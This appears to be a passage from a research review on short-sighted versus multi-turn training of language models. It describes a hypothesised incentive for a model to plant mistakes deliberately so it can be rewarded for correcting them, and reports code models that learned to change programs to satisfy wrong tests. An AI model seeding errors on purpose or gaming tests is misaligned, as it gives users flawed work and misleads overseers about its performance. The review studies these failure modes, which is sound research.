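Context swapping didn't help in a simulated news service. In this simulation, showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users became more loyal if they liked what they saw. Selecting recommenders for accurate predictions made the audience change faster and users' interests drift further. The researchers designed the simulation to produce some drift even without selection, so the result shows only that selection can increase it.

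### Mistakes planted for the next round of training

The mistake-seeding hypothesis, which a commentator proposed online in 2026, applies this reasoning to language models. Training usually rewards a chatbot only for its latest reply, so an earlier reply with a mistake gets no credit when the model later corrects it. But developers may also use conversations the model wrote as prompts for its next round of training.

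Suppose the model has two habits. One is to answer carefully, and the other is to make small mistakes and correct any mistake already in the conversation. If the judge rewards corrections, the second habit scores higher when the prompts contain more mistakes. Its replies add mistakes to the next round's prompts, so over many rounds it might overtake the careful habit, even if it scored lower at first.

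The hypothesis isn't based on any experiment with language models. The nearest evidence comes from Krueger and colleagues, who used tiny learners and an outer loop that selected whole learners by their rewards. Doing the same with a large population of language models would be very expensive. Developers do choose between versions of a model, but far less often than an outer loop that selects every few steps.

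The argument also needs strong assumptions. Suppose training keeps 90% of careful replies whatever the prompt, but keeps 75% of replies from the mistake-prone habit when the prompt contains no mistake and 95% when it does. The mistake-prone habit then spreads faster than the careful one only if more than three quarters of the prompts contain a mistake. Below that level, it might still spread for a few rounds by displacing even worse habits, but the careful habit would spread faster.

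Both habits are also trained on the same prompts, so one can correct a mistake the other planted, much as context swapping gives the benefit of cooperation to a different learner. If careful replies correct mistakes just as well, planting mistakes brings no advantage. The hypothesis therefore holds only if the judge prefers the mistake-prone habit's corrections, for example because it rewards needless corrections. Researchers could test the hypothesis by training one small model for several rounds on its own conversations and another on conversations from a fixed model, then comparing how many mistakes each makes in its first replies.

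### Revising code one turn at a time

The harm from short-sighted training depends on how far early actions limit later ones. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, argue that it does little harm when a model writes a program, sees which tests failed and tries again. They call this task *one-step recoverable*, because the best policy can write a correct program on the next turn whatever the model has written so far. If a correct program earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a bad draft's advantage under that policy is −1 at worst.

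This property also means an agent loses little by making mistakes on purpose. Ignoring later rewards in code revision therefore removes a strong incentive to make them, with little downside.

Jain and colleagues' method, µCode, uses a learned checker to find the best program the model has written for each problem, then trains the model to write that program at every turn. A bad draft gets no credit for the good program that follows. On HumanEval, a model with 1 billion parameters solved 35.4% of the problems after training with µCode and 33.5% after training on whole exchanges that ended in success. A model with 8 billion parameters did better with µCode on another set of problems (62.3% compared with 57.7%) but worse on HumanEval (57.9% compared with 59.8%).

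*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects exchanges from a reference model, cuts them off at different turns, and trains a model to write only the next program. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, this raised the accuracy of two 8-billion-parameter models by 9.0 and 6.2 points, to 31.7% and 38.5%. The method did at least as well as two others that train on whole exchanges. Chen and colleagues prove that training on single turns closely approximates training on whole exchanges if the trained model stays close to the reference model, though the possible gap grows with the number of turns.

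Single-turn training doesn't correct faults within a turn. In the first version of their study, Chen and colleagues gave two models 184 problems, each with the expected outputs of two tests swapped, so no correct program could pass those tests. They counted how often each model changed its program to satisfy a wrong test. After training, which included some initial fine-tuning, the count rose from 61 to 196 for one model and from 229 to 855 for the other. Adding examples with wrong tests to the training data reduced the counts to 119 and 85. The study didn't include models trained on whole exchanges in this comparison, so it can't show whether single-turn training makes this fault more or less common than whole-exchange training does.

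*MURPHY* (2025) takes the opposite approach and passes later rewards back to earlier attempts, but only to those that failed. One of its two rules adds the discounted average reward of the follow-up attempts to the failed attempt's own reward, then divides the sum by the number of turns from that attempt to the last. With two turns and rewards between 0 and 1, a failed first attempt always ends up with less than the 1 that a successful first attempt gets, so passing rewards back doesn't have to make failing first more rewarding than succeeding immediately.

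These methods all deal with programs that a model can rewrite on the next turn. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't recover that way. If training credits each action only with its own reward, the agent won't learn to avoid such a loss unless that reward, or the overseer's approval, already accounts for it.
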